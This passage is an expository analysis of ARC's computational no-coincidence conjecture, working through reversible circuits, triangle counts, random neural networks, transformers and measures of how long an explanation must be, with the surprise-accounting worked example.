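An input ends in $n$ zeros when $z$ is all zeros. The output then ends in $n$ zeros if $B(x) = 1$ and in $n$ ones if $B(x) = 0$. So $C'$ has a hit exactly when some $x$ makes B output 1, that is, when B is satisfiable. Therefore $C'$ has P if and only if B is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here by mistake.) For example, if B computes "$x_1$ AND NOT $x_1$", it never outputs 1, so $C'$ always flips $z$ and has P. If B computes "$x_1$ AND $x_2$", the input with $x = 11$ and $z = 00$ is a hit.

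Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so deciding P is at least as hard. The proof must also build $C'$ from small reversible gates, which need spare wires to hold intermediate results and must restore those wires afterward. Jordan (2013) dealt with a similar difficulty in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, which shows that deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete even if they must also agree on the spare wires.

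Suppose V had to reject every circuit without P, whatever the advice. V would then be complete and perfectly sound for a coNP-hard question, so NP would equal coNP, by the same argument as for "always outputs TRUE" in the first section. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then P has short certificates that V can check. The 100% version of the conjecture is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC thinks is false.

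With 99%, V only has to recognize structure that random circuits lack and that might give rise to P, without being certain that C has P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ without any visible pattern. The first $n$ bits then don't affect whether the output ends in $n$ zeros, so only $2^n$ inputs matter. Each gives an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so one is expected to do so, and the chance that none do and the circuit has P is about $1/e$, or 37%. V can accept every circuit of this form, including the 63% without P, because random circuits almost never leave $n$ bits unchanged. It therefore accepts all those with P, even though it can't distinguish them from the rest.

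An accepted advice string is therefore weaker than a proof. Like a heuristic argument, it gives a reason why C might have P.

### Can the error rate be reduced?

The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, suspects that the share of random circuits a verifier wrongly accepts could shrink exponentially with $n$. De Bona has tried to derive stronger versions of the conjecture from the original one.

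His argument starts from a verifier V that wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits without P. Each wrongly accepted circuit has a short certificate, consisting of the advice string that V accepts and a hit that shows the circuit lacks P. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time translation can turn any circuit C into a circuit $f(C)$ that has a hit exactly when V wrongly accepts C.

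De Bona's new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and $f(C)$, each with its own advice string. If C has P, it isn't a mistake, so $f(C)$ has P and V accepts both. If C is a mistake, $f(C)$ has a hit, and V may reject it. De Bona assumes there is always a suitable translation for which V rejects at least a fixed fraction δ of these translated mistakes. The error rate then falls to $1\% \times (1-\delta)$, and repeating the step lowers it further. With δ at 10%, 22 rounds reduce it to about 0.1%.

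Two things limit what this proves. The translation might preserve whatever structure led V to wrongly accept a circuit, in which case V would accept every such circuit after translation too, and the error rate would not fall. The running time may also become very large. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, 22 rounds raise that size to a power of about four million. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate, but it grows exponentially as the permitted error rate shrinks.

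De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, and suggests that the stronger version should lower our confidence in the original. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible too, given how fast the required computation grows as the permitted error rate falls. Neyman points out that if the computation grew only in proportion to the logarithm of one over the error rate, one could make the permitted error rate smaller than one divided by the number of circuits. For $n = 17$ this means an error rate below $10^{-33{,}728}$, whose logarithm is still manageable. V would then never be wrong, so NP would equal coNP. Neyman therefore doubts that anyone could easily show that the computation grows so slowly.

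### Do some truths have no short reason?

Some critics cite Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that in any sufficiently strong formal system, some theorems have only extremely long proofs, although a stronger system can prove them briefly. The critics also point to mathematical patterns that hold for an enormous number of cases and then fail. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if an outrageous-looking pattern never turned out to have only an extremely long proof.

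ARC answers that the reason π need not be a proof in any particular system, and that V may accept some circuits that lack P. The critics reply that any formal language for heuristic arguments will have its own blind spots. But logic alone doesn't settle the question, because every circuit with P has a finite proof, by enumeration, that it has P. Whether a much shorter reason always exists remains open.

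Refuting the conjecture with an explicit family of circuits would require proving that every circuit in the family has P. That proof has a fixed length, so it could serve as the advice string, with small changes for each circuit. A verifier that accepts ordinary mathematical proofs as advice would therefore handle the whole family. A refutation would have to show that, for every verifier, there are circuits that have P but no advice string the verifier accepts, without giving a family that provably has P.

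Another objection comes from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some simple systems do is to run them. Suppose we pick an arbitrary program that takes 15,000 bits to describe, run it for 15,000 steps and find that it hasn't stopped. It may never stop, and there may be no reason why. Critics expect most mathematical truths to be like this, and think mathematicians rarely notice because they choose to study statements with more structure.

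Hilton's criterion allows for many truths of this kind. It isn't surprising that some programs never stop, so the principle doesn't imply that there is a reason in each case. The disagreement is about whether a truth can be both extremely surprising and irreducible. Counting circuits gives ARC some support, since it shows that luck should not produce P once $n$ is large. But the count assumes that a circuit without visible structure behaves like a random permutation, and a critic can reject that assumption.

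Aaronson doubts ARC's claim in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Discussing a version of the conjecture for neural networks, he suggests that a network with such an unlikely property may typically have it for an "inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can see how. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that no polynomial-time observer learns more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs.

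Deliberate obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture, because the conjecture only says that π exists, not that anyone can find it. For an obfuscated circuit C, π could consist of the original circuit and the random choices used to rewrite it. V could then repeat the rewriting, check that it gives C, and look in the original for the reason C has P. ARC hopes to do something similar for neural networks by recording structure as training creates it. Aaronson's doubt therefore depends on whether a circuit that nobody obfuscated can have P for an equally well-hidden reason, with no short original to put in π.

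### True for the wrong reason

The conjecture could also be true without providing any explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that V might accept advice strings that don't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. If NP equals coNP, for example, every circuit with P has a short certificate, but the certificate need not show how the circuit works. The abandoned version with one output bit shows how easily this can happen, since seven test runs would have been enough to meet its conditions if random circuits behaved like random functions. ARC thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than to make it false.

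Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, left believing that ARC's plan to combine logic and statistics could not work. He changed his mind after Aaronson explained the role of the no-coincidence principle to him, and he now thinks that reasons for surprising behavior have to include both logic and statistics. In one of his examples, an output bit is always 0 and turns out to depend on only three input bits. A random function of three bits gives 0 on all eight inputs with probability 1/256, so knowing this makes the constant output much less surprising. In another example, a circuit always outputs 0 because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none, so the reason is the truth of a mathematical statement and involves no statistics.

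Vaintrob still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of "everything happens for a reason" to be false or unprovable, because of problems from logic and cryptography. He would like ARC to spend less time on universal claims and more on particular systems where it can run experiments.

### Prospects for settling the conjecture

Disproving the conjecture would be a major result in complexity theory. The conjecture is true if NP equals coNP, so a disproof would show that the two classes differ. That would imply that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP, which would settle the P versus NP problem.

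ARC expects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, because nobody can rule out that some large circuit has P by chance. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works. Such a verifier would be a step toward a formal language for heuristic arguments, even if nobody could prove that it met both conditions.

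Aaronson reports that he and his student John Dunbar have not managed to answer the question for neural networks, though they have worked out which random networks it makes sense to ask about. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a different ARC conjecture, about estimating average outputs more accurately than random sampling does. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe the counterexample as only a small setback for the beliefs that matter most to ARC's research.

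The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has said that its confidence in its whole research program depends partly on the no-coincidence conjecture, and that a refutation might lead it to change direction. In June 2026, ARC had no general method for finding and encoding the structure behind a surprising behavior, and it did not fully understand any nontrivial example. In a post that month, it called continued failure to find good examples in simple models "a huge red flag".

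## How must the limits change for graphs and neural networks?

The reversible-circuit conjecture limits V to polynomial time, which rules out checking every input only because those circuits have exponentially many inputs. The same limit is too loose for graphs, and two versions of the conjecture for neural networks have related problems.

### Counting triangles

ARC tried its principle on triangle counts before it settled on circuits. Its graphs have three groups of $n$ vertices (points), and edges (lines) run only between different groups, so there are $3n^2$ possible edges. A random graph contains each possible edge independently with probability $p$, where $p$ is about $n^{-0.5}$. A triangle is three vertices, one from each group, with an edge between each pair.

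With $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, a random graph has about 3 million edges and an average of $n^3p^3$, or 1 million, triangles. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is about 2,000. (It would be 1,000 if triangles occurred independently, but many of them share an edge.)

ARC calls a triangle count an outrageous coincidence if it is at least of order $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. For $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{1.75}$ is 10 million, about 4,500 standard deviations above the average. The extra $\varepsilon$ allows for the number of possible graphs, $2^{3n^2}$. If triangle counts followed a bell curve, we would expect no graph of this size to have more than about 42 million triangles by chance.

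To count the triangles directly, V goes through the million edges between the first two groups. For each edge, it checks which of one endpoint's 100 or so neighbors in the third group are also neighbors of the other endpoint. This takes about $10^8$ steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

ARC's proposition states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some linear-time V reads the list of edges and an advice string and meets two conditions:

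- For every graph with at least order $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles, if $n$ is large enough, V accepts some π whose length is at most proportional to the number of edges.
- For a random graph, the probability that V accepts any π at all tends to zero as $n$ grows.

The count above takes about $n^2$ steps, while the graph has only about $3n^{1.5}$ edges, so V no longer has time for it.

### Why the proposition is true

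We can write the graph as three $n$-by-$n$ tables A, B and C, one for each pair of groups, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and a 0 elsewhere. The number of triangles is $\mathrm{tr}(ABC)$, the sum of $A_{ij}B_{jk}C_{ki}$ over all $i$, $j$ and $k$. ARC gives a formula of this kind as a hint and leaves the proof as an exercise. One solution follows.

Subtract $p$ from every entry of A and call the result $A'$. The count then splits into two parts:

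$$\mathrm{tr}(ABC) = p \cdot (\text{number of two-edge paths through } B \text{ and } C) + \mathrm{tr}(A'BC).$$

V can calculate the number of paths from the number of edges at each vertex. In a random graph, the first part is about 1 million. If it is far larger, or if the number of edges is unusual, V accepts immediately. V can do this because random graphs almost never have either property.

In all other cases the surplus triangles must come from the second part, which is at most $s\sqrt{bc}$. Here $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of edges in B and C, and $s$ is the largest possible value of $u^{T}A'v$ when $u$ and $v$ are lists of $n$ numbers and the squares in each list add up to 1. For $n = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{bc}$ is about 1 million, so a graph with 50 million triangles must have an $s$ of about 49 or more. In a random graph $s$ is close to $2\sqrt{np}$, which is 20.

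The advice string consists of $u$ and $v$. V computes $u^{T}A'v$ in one pass over the edges and accepts if the result is above a threshold such as 25. No advice gives a result that high for a typical random graph. For a random graph with general $n$, $s$ is about $2n^{0.25}$ and $\sqrt{bc}$ is about $n^{1.5}$, so their product is about $2n^{1.75}$, which explains the exponent 1.75.

Sometimes $u$ and $v$ correspond to a recognizable reason. Suppose someone picks 216 vertices in each group and adds every possible edge between chosen vertices in different groups. This takes about 140,000 edges, less than 5% of the total, and creates $216^3$, or about 10 million, triangles. If $u$ and $v$ mark the chosen vertices in the first two groups, $u^{T}A'v$ is about 214.

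### Linear time still permits a partial count

V can also satisfy the proposition without any such reason. In an example that is not ARC's, the 10,000 vertices of one group form 100 blocks of 100, and π is the number of one block, which takes seven bits. V computes the exact number of triangles that pass through this block. Each vertex in the block has about 100 neighbors in each of the other groups, so V tests $100 \times 100 \times 100$, or 1 million, possible triangles, which is fewer than the number of edges.

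In a random graph, every block has about 10,000 triangles. If a graph has 10 million triangles, at least one block has 100,000 or more, since the blocks cannot all be below average. V accepts if the count exceeds 50,000 or if the numbers of edges are plainly unusual. With about $\sqrt{n}$ blocks, the same method works for every large $n$. It meets both of ARC's conditions, but π only identifies the block to count, and V enumerates 1% of the possibilities. With a lower cutoff, V would even detect a graph with 2 million triangles, which ARC would not call outrageous.

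A randomized verifier would not need the seven bits. It could pick a thousand random two-edge paths and check whether about 1% or about 10% of them close into triangles. Many algorithms approximate the number of triangles without reading the whole graph. *Testable algorithms for approximately counting edges and triangles in sublinear time* (2025) studies algorithms that receive advice about how dense the graph can get, and proves that protecting against misleading advice unavoidably takes extra work. A linear-time limit therefore rules out exact counting by the obvious method but allows sampling.

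### Polygons and permanents

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended ARC's proposition to polygons with $k$ sides. The graph has $k$ groups of vertices arranged in a cycle, with edges only between neighboring groups, and the number of polygons is $\mathrm{tr}(A_1A_2\cdots A_k)$. V can again separate what the path counts predict from what is left over.

They also extended it to permanents. The permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ table is the sum of $n!$ products, one for each way to choose $n$ entries so that every row and every column contains exactly one of them. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign, which makes it much easier to compute. The permanent is #P-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI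 proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

A quantity can be hard to compute even though its surprising values are easy to explain. The permanent is an example, though Vaintrob and Bhatt may argue this differently. The permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ table $A$ is at most $s^n$, where $s$ is now the largest value of $u^{T}Av$ for the table itself. For a 100-by-100 table of random plus and minus ones, $s$ is about 20. A permanent above $10^{140}$ requires an $s$ of at least 25, so $u$ and $v$ again show that the table is unusual. V needs about 10,000 multiplications to check them, whereas the definition of the permanent has about $10^{158}$ terms.

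ARC concluded that the principle holds in these settings for a relatively uninteresting reason: the settings are not rich enough. In the proofs above, one type of evidence covers every surprising case, but a reversible circuit can have its property for many unrelated reasons, and V has to allow for all of them.

### Which random networks behave like random functions?

A no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks needs a suitable kind of random network. Deep random circuits of AND and OR gates mostly give the same output for every input, so ARC abandoned them. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows when random neural networks avoid this problem.

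The networks have $n$ neurons in every layer. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by random weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed activation function σ to the sum. The weights are drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, with its width chosen to keep the typical size of the sums constant from layer to layer. If $n$ is very large, the sums also follow a bell curve, and the network's outputs on two inputs are independent exactly when their correlation is zero.

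The correlation changes in a simple way. If it is $k$ in one layer, then in the next it is

$$C(k) = q_0 + q_1k + q_2k^2 + q_3k^3 + \cdots,$$

where the coefficients $q_0, q_1, \ldots$ depend on σ, are never negative and add up to 1. Dunbar and Aaronson derive this by writing σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the bell curve. The coefficient $q_0$ is the square of σ's average, divided by the average of σ², with both averages taken over the standard bell curve.

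Suppose σ has average zero, so that $q_0 = 0$. The higher powers of $k$ are closer to zero than $k$ itself, so each layer brings the correlation closer to zero, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. If $q_0$ is positive, even two inputs with no correlation acquire some in the next layer, and it never dies away. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has average zero. (A function that only rescales its input leaves every correlation as it was.)

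The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive, about 0.4. According to the formula, ten ReLU layers raise the correlation between two inputs from 0.5 to about 0.90. If we subtract this average from ReLU's output, ten layers instead lower the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.05. Tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, has an average of zero without adjustment.

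Depth matters because some inputs are almost identical. Two lists of 1,000 plus and minus ones that differ in one place have a correlation of 0.998. When σ is nonlinear and has average zero, each layer initially multiplies the small gap between the correlation and 1 by a constant greater than 1. Separating two such lists of length $n$ therefore takes a number of layers proportional to $\log n$.

### The trade-off between independence and width

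Real networks have a finite width $n$, which adds dependence of order $1/n$ between the outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson handle this with an approximation that ignores effects of order $1/n^2$, taken from a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. They find that making the dependence exponentially small in the depth generally requires a width exponential in the depth. With a depth proportional to $\log n$, they establish only polynomially small dependence. By contrast, random reversible circuits of polynomial size achieve exponentially small dependence.

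The difference matters for rare events. With $n = 100$, an error of order $1/n$ is about 1%, but the probability that 100 independent outputs are all negative is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. A theorem with an error of 1% is almost useless for estimating probabilities that small.

Dunbar and Aaronson note that exponentially small dependence may require exponentially large width. But a polynomial-time V could then enumerate the inputs, as it can when padding makes a circuit large. For example, a network with 20 input bits and a width of $2^{20}$, about a million, has about $10^{12}$ weights per layer. Running all million inputs takes about $10^{18}$ operations per layer, and a time limit equal to the square of the network's size allows at least $10^{24}$. Limiting V to linear time, as ARC did for graphs, would allow only a few forward passes.

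### Checking the arithmetic of the network conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, width $n$ and depth proportional to $\log n$. Each input vector has $n$ entries, each $1$ or $-1$, so there are $2^n$ possible vectors. Keeping the width at $n$ rules out enumerating them. A network has property P if no input vector makes all $n$ outputs negative. V must meet the same two conditions as in ARC's conjecture.

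They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They say that if such a conjecture holds, it would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it fails, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models.

However, P is not rare in these networks. The following calculation is not Dunbar and Aaronson's. For any one input, each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other outputs, because each has its own random weights in the last layer. All $n$ outputs are therefore negative with probability $2^{-n}$. With $2^n$ inputs, the expected number of all-negative outputs is exactly 1. If different inputs give independent outputs, the chance that there are none is

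$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

A tanh network without constant terms has one exact dependence, since reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of every output. Accounting for this leaves $2^{n-1}$ pairs of inputs, each of which contains an all-negative output with probability $2 \cdot 2^{-n}$. The chance of P is still close to $1/e$.

So V would have to accept about 37% of random networks to accept every one that has P, but the conjecture allows it to accept at most 1%. No verifier can meet both requirements, however much time or advice it has.

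Assuming some dependence between the inputs does not easily fix the conjecture. Flipping the signs of all the weights into one output neuron gives an equally likely network, so every pattern of plus and minus signs is equally likely to be missing from the outputs. The chance of P therefore equals the average share of the $2^n$ sign patterns that a network never produces. To keep this below 1%, the $2^n$ inputs would have to reach more than 99% of the patterns on average, so the network would have to be almost a permutation of sign patterns. A random function reaches only about 63% of the patterns.

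Applying the 99% only to networks without P would remove the contradiction, but V would then have to recognize networks that have P by chance, and an event with a 37% probability doesn't need a reason to happen.

A better repair follows ARC's circuits, in which each of $2^{2n}$ inputs has a chance to hit a target of only $n$ bits. For even $n$, P could require that the first $n/2$ outputs are never all negative. The expected number of hits is then $2^n \cdot 2^{-n/2} = 2^{n/2}$, and if the hits are independent, the chance of none is about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$. For a network with ten layers and 16 bits per weight, once $n$ reaches 34 this chance is smaller than one divided by the number of possible networks. From that size on, we should not expect any network to have P by luck, provided that random networks are close enough to random functions. The repaired conjecture would need much stronger independence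 than Dunbar and Aaronson establish, since P depends on all $2^n$ inputs together.

### A version for transformers

Random networks with no all-negative outputs are still far from the trained, low-loss networks that ARC wants to explain. A reader of ARC's post sketched a closer version, which uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and a computable process that generates random text. The text must be much more predictable than a uniformly random sequence, because otherwise no transformer could predict it well. Property P is that a transformer has low average loss on this text. V must meet the same two conditions and be deterministic.

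V could ignore π and test the transformer on a sample of inputs, because sampling is the standard way to estimate an average and a rough estimate is enough here. The reader says V cannot do this because a few inputs cannot show that an average is not low. Strictly speaking, the reader is right about that limit, since a transformer can do badly on a thousand texts and still have a low average.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the transformer gave to the word piece that actually came next. Giving each of 50,000 word pieces the same probability results in a loss of 10.8, and a random transformer will usually do no better. Suppose "low" means an average loss of at most 4. A transformer with P then has a loss above 8 on at most half of all texts, since otherwise its average would exceed 4. V can run it on 1,000 random texts and accept if the loss is 8 or less on at least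 400. This test wrongly rejects a transformer with P less than once in a hundred million attempts, and it rejects nearly all random transformers. V therefore needs no explanation, as with ARC's abandoned one-bit circuits.

The sketch requires V to be deterministic, so V cannot draw random texts. It could use a fixed list of 1,000 texts, but some transformer may predict well on all texts except those. V would reject that transformer even though it has P, so V would no longer be complete.

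The advice string can get around this, much as the block number did for triangles. Suppose the process turns $R$ random bits into a text. V contains a fixed list of $R$ different strings of $R$ bits each, and π is another string of the same length. V uses π to decide which bits to flip in every string on the list, turns the resulting strings into texts, and accepts if the loss is at most 8 on at least half of them. Averaged over all possible π, the share of these texts with loss at most 8 equals the probability that the process produces such a text. For a transformer with P, that probability is at least half. Some π must give a share at least as high as this average, so V is complete without using randomness.

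For random transformers, suppose that each text has at most a 1% chance of a loss of 8 or less, independently of the other texts, and that no text repeats. A given π then works with probability at most $2^R \cdot 0.01^{R/2} = 5^{-R}$. There are $2^R$ possible advice strings, so the probability that any of them works is at most $(2/5)^R$, which is about $10^{-398}$ for $R = 1{,}000$. Under these assumptions V satisfies the conjecture, although π contains nothing about the transformer's structure. The Alignment Research Center intends π to be something very different, such as a model of the activity inside the network.

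Even the assumption of independence may be unnecessary. Most complexity theorists expect that every efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic equivalent. If so, V could estimate the average loss without advice. The Alignment Research Center already allowed for pseudorandom inputs, which a deterministic program can generate, when it explained why test runs made its one-bit version trivial.

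It therefore matters little whether V is deterministic. The weakness is in the property, because low average loss shows up on at least half of all texts, while a single input among $2^{2n}$ can break a circuit's property. A conjecture about average loss needs a tighter limit than polynomial time. It could give V less time than sampling takes, or require a more accurate estimate than sampling can produce in the same time.

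## How short must an explanation be?

A definition can limit the length of π as well as V's time. A length limit excludes a table of the network's outputs, which needs an entry for each of the N inputs. It does not exclude enumeration, because the instruction "run this network on every input" fits on one line and produces the same table.

### Short programs that run for a long time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has a very low K because a one-line program can print it, while most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than themselves.

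A circuit with 100 input bits, 1,000 gates and one output bit has an output table with $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$. Describing the circuit takes about 25 bits per gate, or 25,000 bits in total. A program that contains this description and a loop over all inputs will print the whole table, so the table's K is barely more than 25,000 bits. The program would need about $10^{33}$ steps, but K doesn't count running time. Since V already has the circuit, π only needs to contain the loop.

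*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) makes the obvious complaint that a very short program is not much use if it runs for a million years. Leonid Levin's version of the measure adds the logarithm of the running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

$$\mathrm{Kt}(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\{\,|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } x \text{ in at most } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

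For the circuit above, $\log_2 10^{33}$ is about 110. Levin's measure therefore adds 110 bits for $10^{33}$ steps of work to the 25,000 bits for the circuit. Another input bit would double the work and add one bit to the term for work.

A cleverer program could hardly reduce the running-time term of Kt, because any program that prints the table takes at least one step per entry, which contributes at least 100 bits. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives the general bound that Kt is never below the logarithm of the string's length. The Kt of brute force is at most about ten bits higher than that of the best alternative.

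We could instead fix a time limit and count only the length of programs that meet it. But with a limit of $10^{20}$ steps, no program can print $10^{30}$ entries, so the limit excludes good descriptions of the table along with enumeration. Another measure, KT, requires only a program that can produce any single entry on request, and adds the full time this takes, rather than its logarithm, to the program's length. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem by Allender and colleagues that KT and the size of the smallest circuit with that table are each at most a fixed power of the other, apart from a term for the number of input bits. A small network is thus already a short and fast description of its own outputs, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of itself.

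All these measures score descriptions of the table, whereas V needs a reason for a fact about the table. If a circuit outputs TRUE on every input, "print TRUE $2^n$ times" is about the shortest possible description of its behavior, but it restates the property without giving a reason for it.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center has proposed a score that depends on how far an explanation makes the behavior expected. It measures surprise in bits: an event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The score is a sum:

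$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts how often the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or equivalently, how many free choices it contains. The second is the surprise that remains for someone who accepts the explanation. ARC compares the first term to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of the bound it proves. The two terms have the advantage that both are measured in bits, so we can add them.

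ARC's worked example is the circuit from the first section, which has 8 input bits and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415, bits. Over 256 inputs this comes to 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25.

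The next observation is that the NOT gates differ between the two halves in the first layer and match in later layers. Describing this takes 1 bit for each of the 15 pairs of wires, so the explanation is now 16 bits long.

Because of this pattern, the paired wires in the first layer always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one gate of a pair is AND and the other is OR, their outputs are also opposite. If both are AND or both are OR, their outputs agree on half of the inputs, as unrelated bits would. Before anyone looks at the gates, these two cases are equally likely, so the correlation shrinks to −0.5. It halves in each later layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. Both inputs to that gate are then FALSE with probability $0.25 \times (1 - 0.125)$, or about 21.9%, so the output is TRUE with probability 78.1%. The remaining surprise is 91.17 bits and the total is 107.17, which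 is almost no improvement.

The improvement comes from the last observation, that the lower half swaps AND and OR gates. Describing this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The output then has to be TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
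| All of these and pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

To judge whether a better explanation could bring the total below 23, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. That amount is known here because ARC built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. This procedure settles the same 23 yes-or-no questions that the explanation lists. When the two amounts match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

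Enumeration scores much worse under surprise accounting than under Levin's measure. Levin's measure adds about one bit for the loop for each bit of the input, while surprise accounting adds one bit for each possible input, because it counts every TRUE as a separate coincidence. For a mirrored circuit of any size, the full explanation takes as many bits as the verifier in the first section makes checks, and enumeration takes as many bits as it makes runs.

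However, this result depends on who estimates the probabilities. Someone who could run the circuit on every input in their head would give "always TRUE" a probability of 1 from the start, and the empty explanation would score zero. The Alignment Research Center describes the probabilities as the odds that a smart gambler with limited computing power would accept. So surprise accounting replaces a length limit with a better score, but it still needs a limit on computation.

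### When a lookup table is good enough

Some behavior has no hidden pattern, as with the network that memorized a phone book. Suppose the book lists the seven-digit numbers of 1,000 people. A random guess is right once in ten million, so each correct answer carries 23.25 bits of surprise, or about 23,250 bits in total. A lookup table of the stored numbers removes all of that surprise but takes about 23,250 bits to state, so it is no better than having no explanation. If the numbers are random, no other explanation will do better.

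The Alignment Research Center says the lookup table is good enough in such a case. The comparison with optimization leads to the same conclusion, since training had to select weights that encode 23,250 bits of arbitrary data. But suppose all the numbers begin with the same three digits, and one part of the network supplies those digits for every name. Describing this takes about 10 bits and saves about 10 bits per person, which lowers the total to about 13,300. The full table is then no longer the best explanation, although it is just as accurate as before.

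A table is therefore acceptable only if no explanation has a lower total. We usually can't show that none exists, because someone may always notice another pattern. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, and ARC does not expect anyone to do better than treating its outputs as random.

### Three limits on the advice string

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed limits of different strictness on the length of π. Its conjecture about reversible circuits allows any length that is polynomial in the size of the circuit. In a footnote, ARC adds that the conjecture is probably true even if π must be nearly linear, meaning proportional to the circuit's size apart from logarithmic factors. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a stricter limit in its matching sampling principle, which concerns estimates of a network's average output.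 Under this principle, the length of π may be at most proportional to that of θ, the list of the network's parameters.

| Limit on π | An example of such a limit | Value for a size $s$ of $10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $s^2$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Nearly linear | $s \log_2 s$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Linear | $s$ | $10^{12}$ |

With a limit of $s^2$, an explanation could list a trillion-parameter network's outputs on $10^{24}$ inputs, far more than any training set contains. The linear limit is much tighter, but it always leaves enough room to list memorized facts, because a network cannot store more bits of arbitrary data than its parameters hold.

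ARC's practical reason for the linear limit is that it wants to learn π alongside θ while the network trains. Each training step includes a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and a backward pass through π should be as fast as one through θ. Training with an explanation a thousand times larger than the network would take far too much computation.

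ARC's other reason is philosophical. It thinks any object's structure has a compact description, because an object with much more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. In one sense this is trivially true, since θ is already a description that determines everything the network does. Any further bits can only save computation, so the substantive claim is that advice as long as θ saves enough computation.

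Mathematics offers a possible counterexample to the idea that explanations are short. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, recalls looking with colleagues for heuristic explanations of famous theorems and conjectures. They nearly always found one that seemed hardly more complex than the statement itself, but they found no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which mathematicians overwhelmingly believe. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

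The linear limit still leaves two loopholes. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, a table of outputs on the training set grows at the same rate and stays within the limit. And if the question is a single average, π can just contain the answer, which takes a few dozen bits. ARC therefore requires the same π to work for many questions, drawn at random after π is fixed. A stored answer doesn't help with the other questions, and neither does a table that doesn't cover them.

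### Structure as compression

To make π short yet useful for many questions, ARC suggests that it contain a compressed version of the network. The intuition is that "structure implies efficient compression", meaning that if a network has structure that would mislead a simple estimator, someone who understood that structure could write the network down more briefly.

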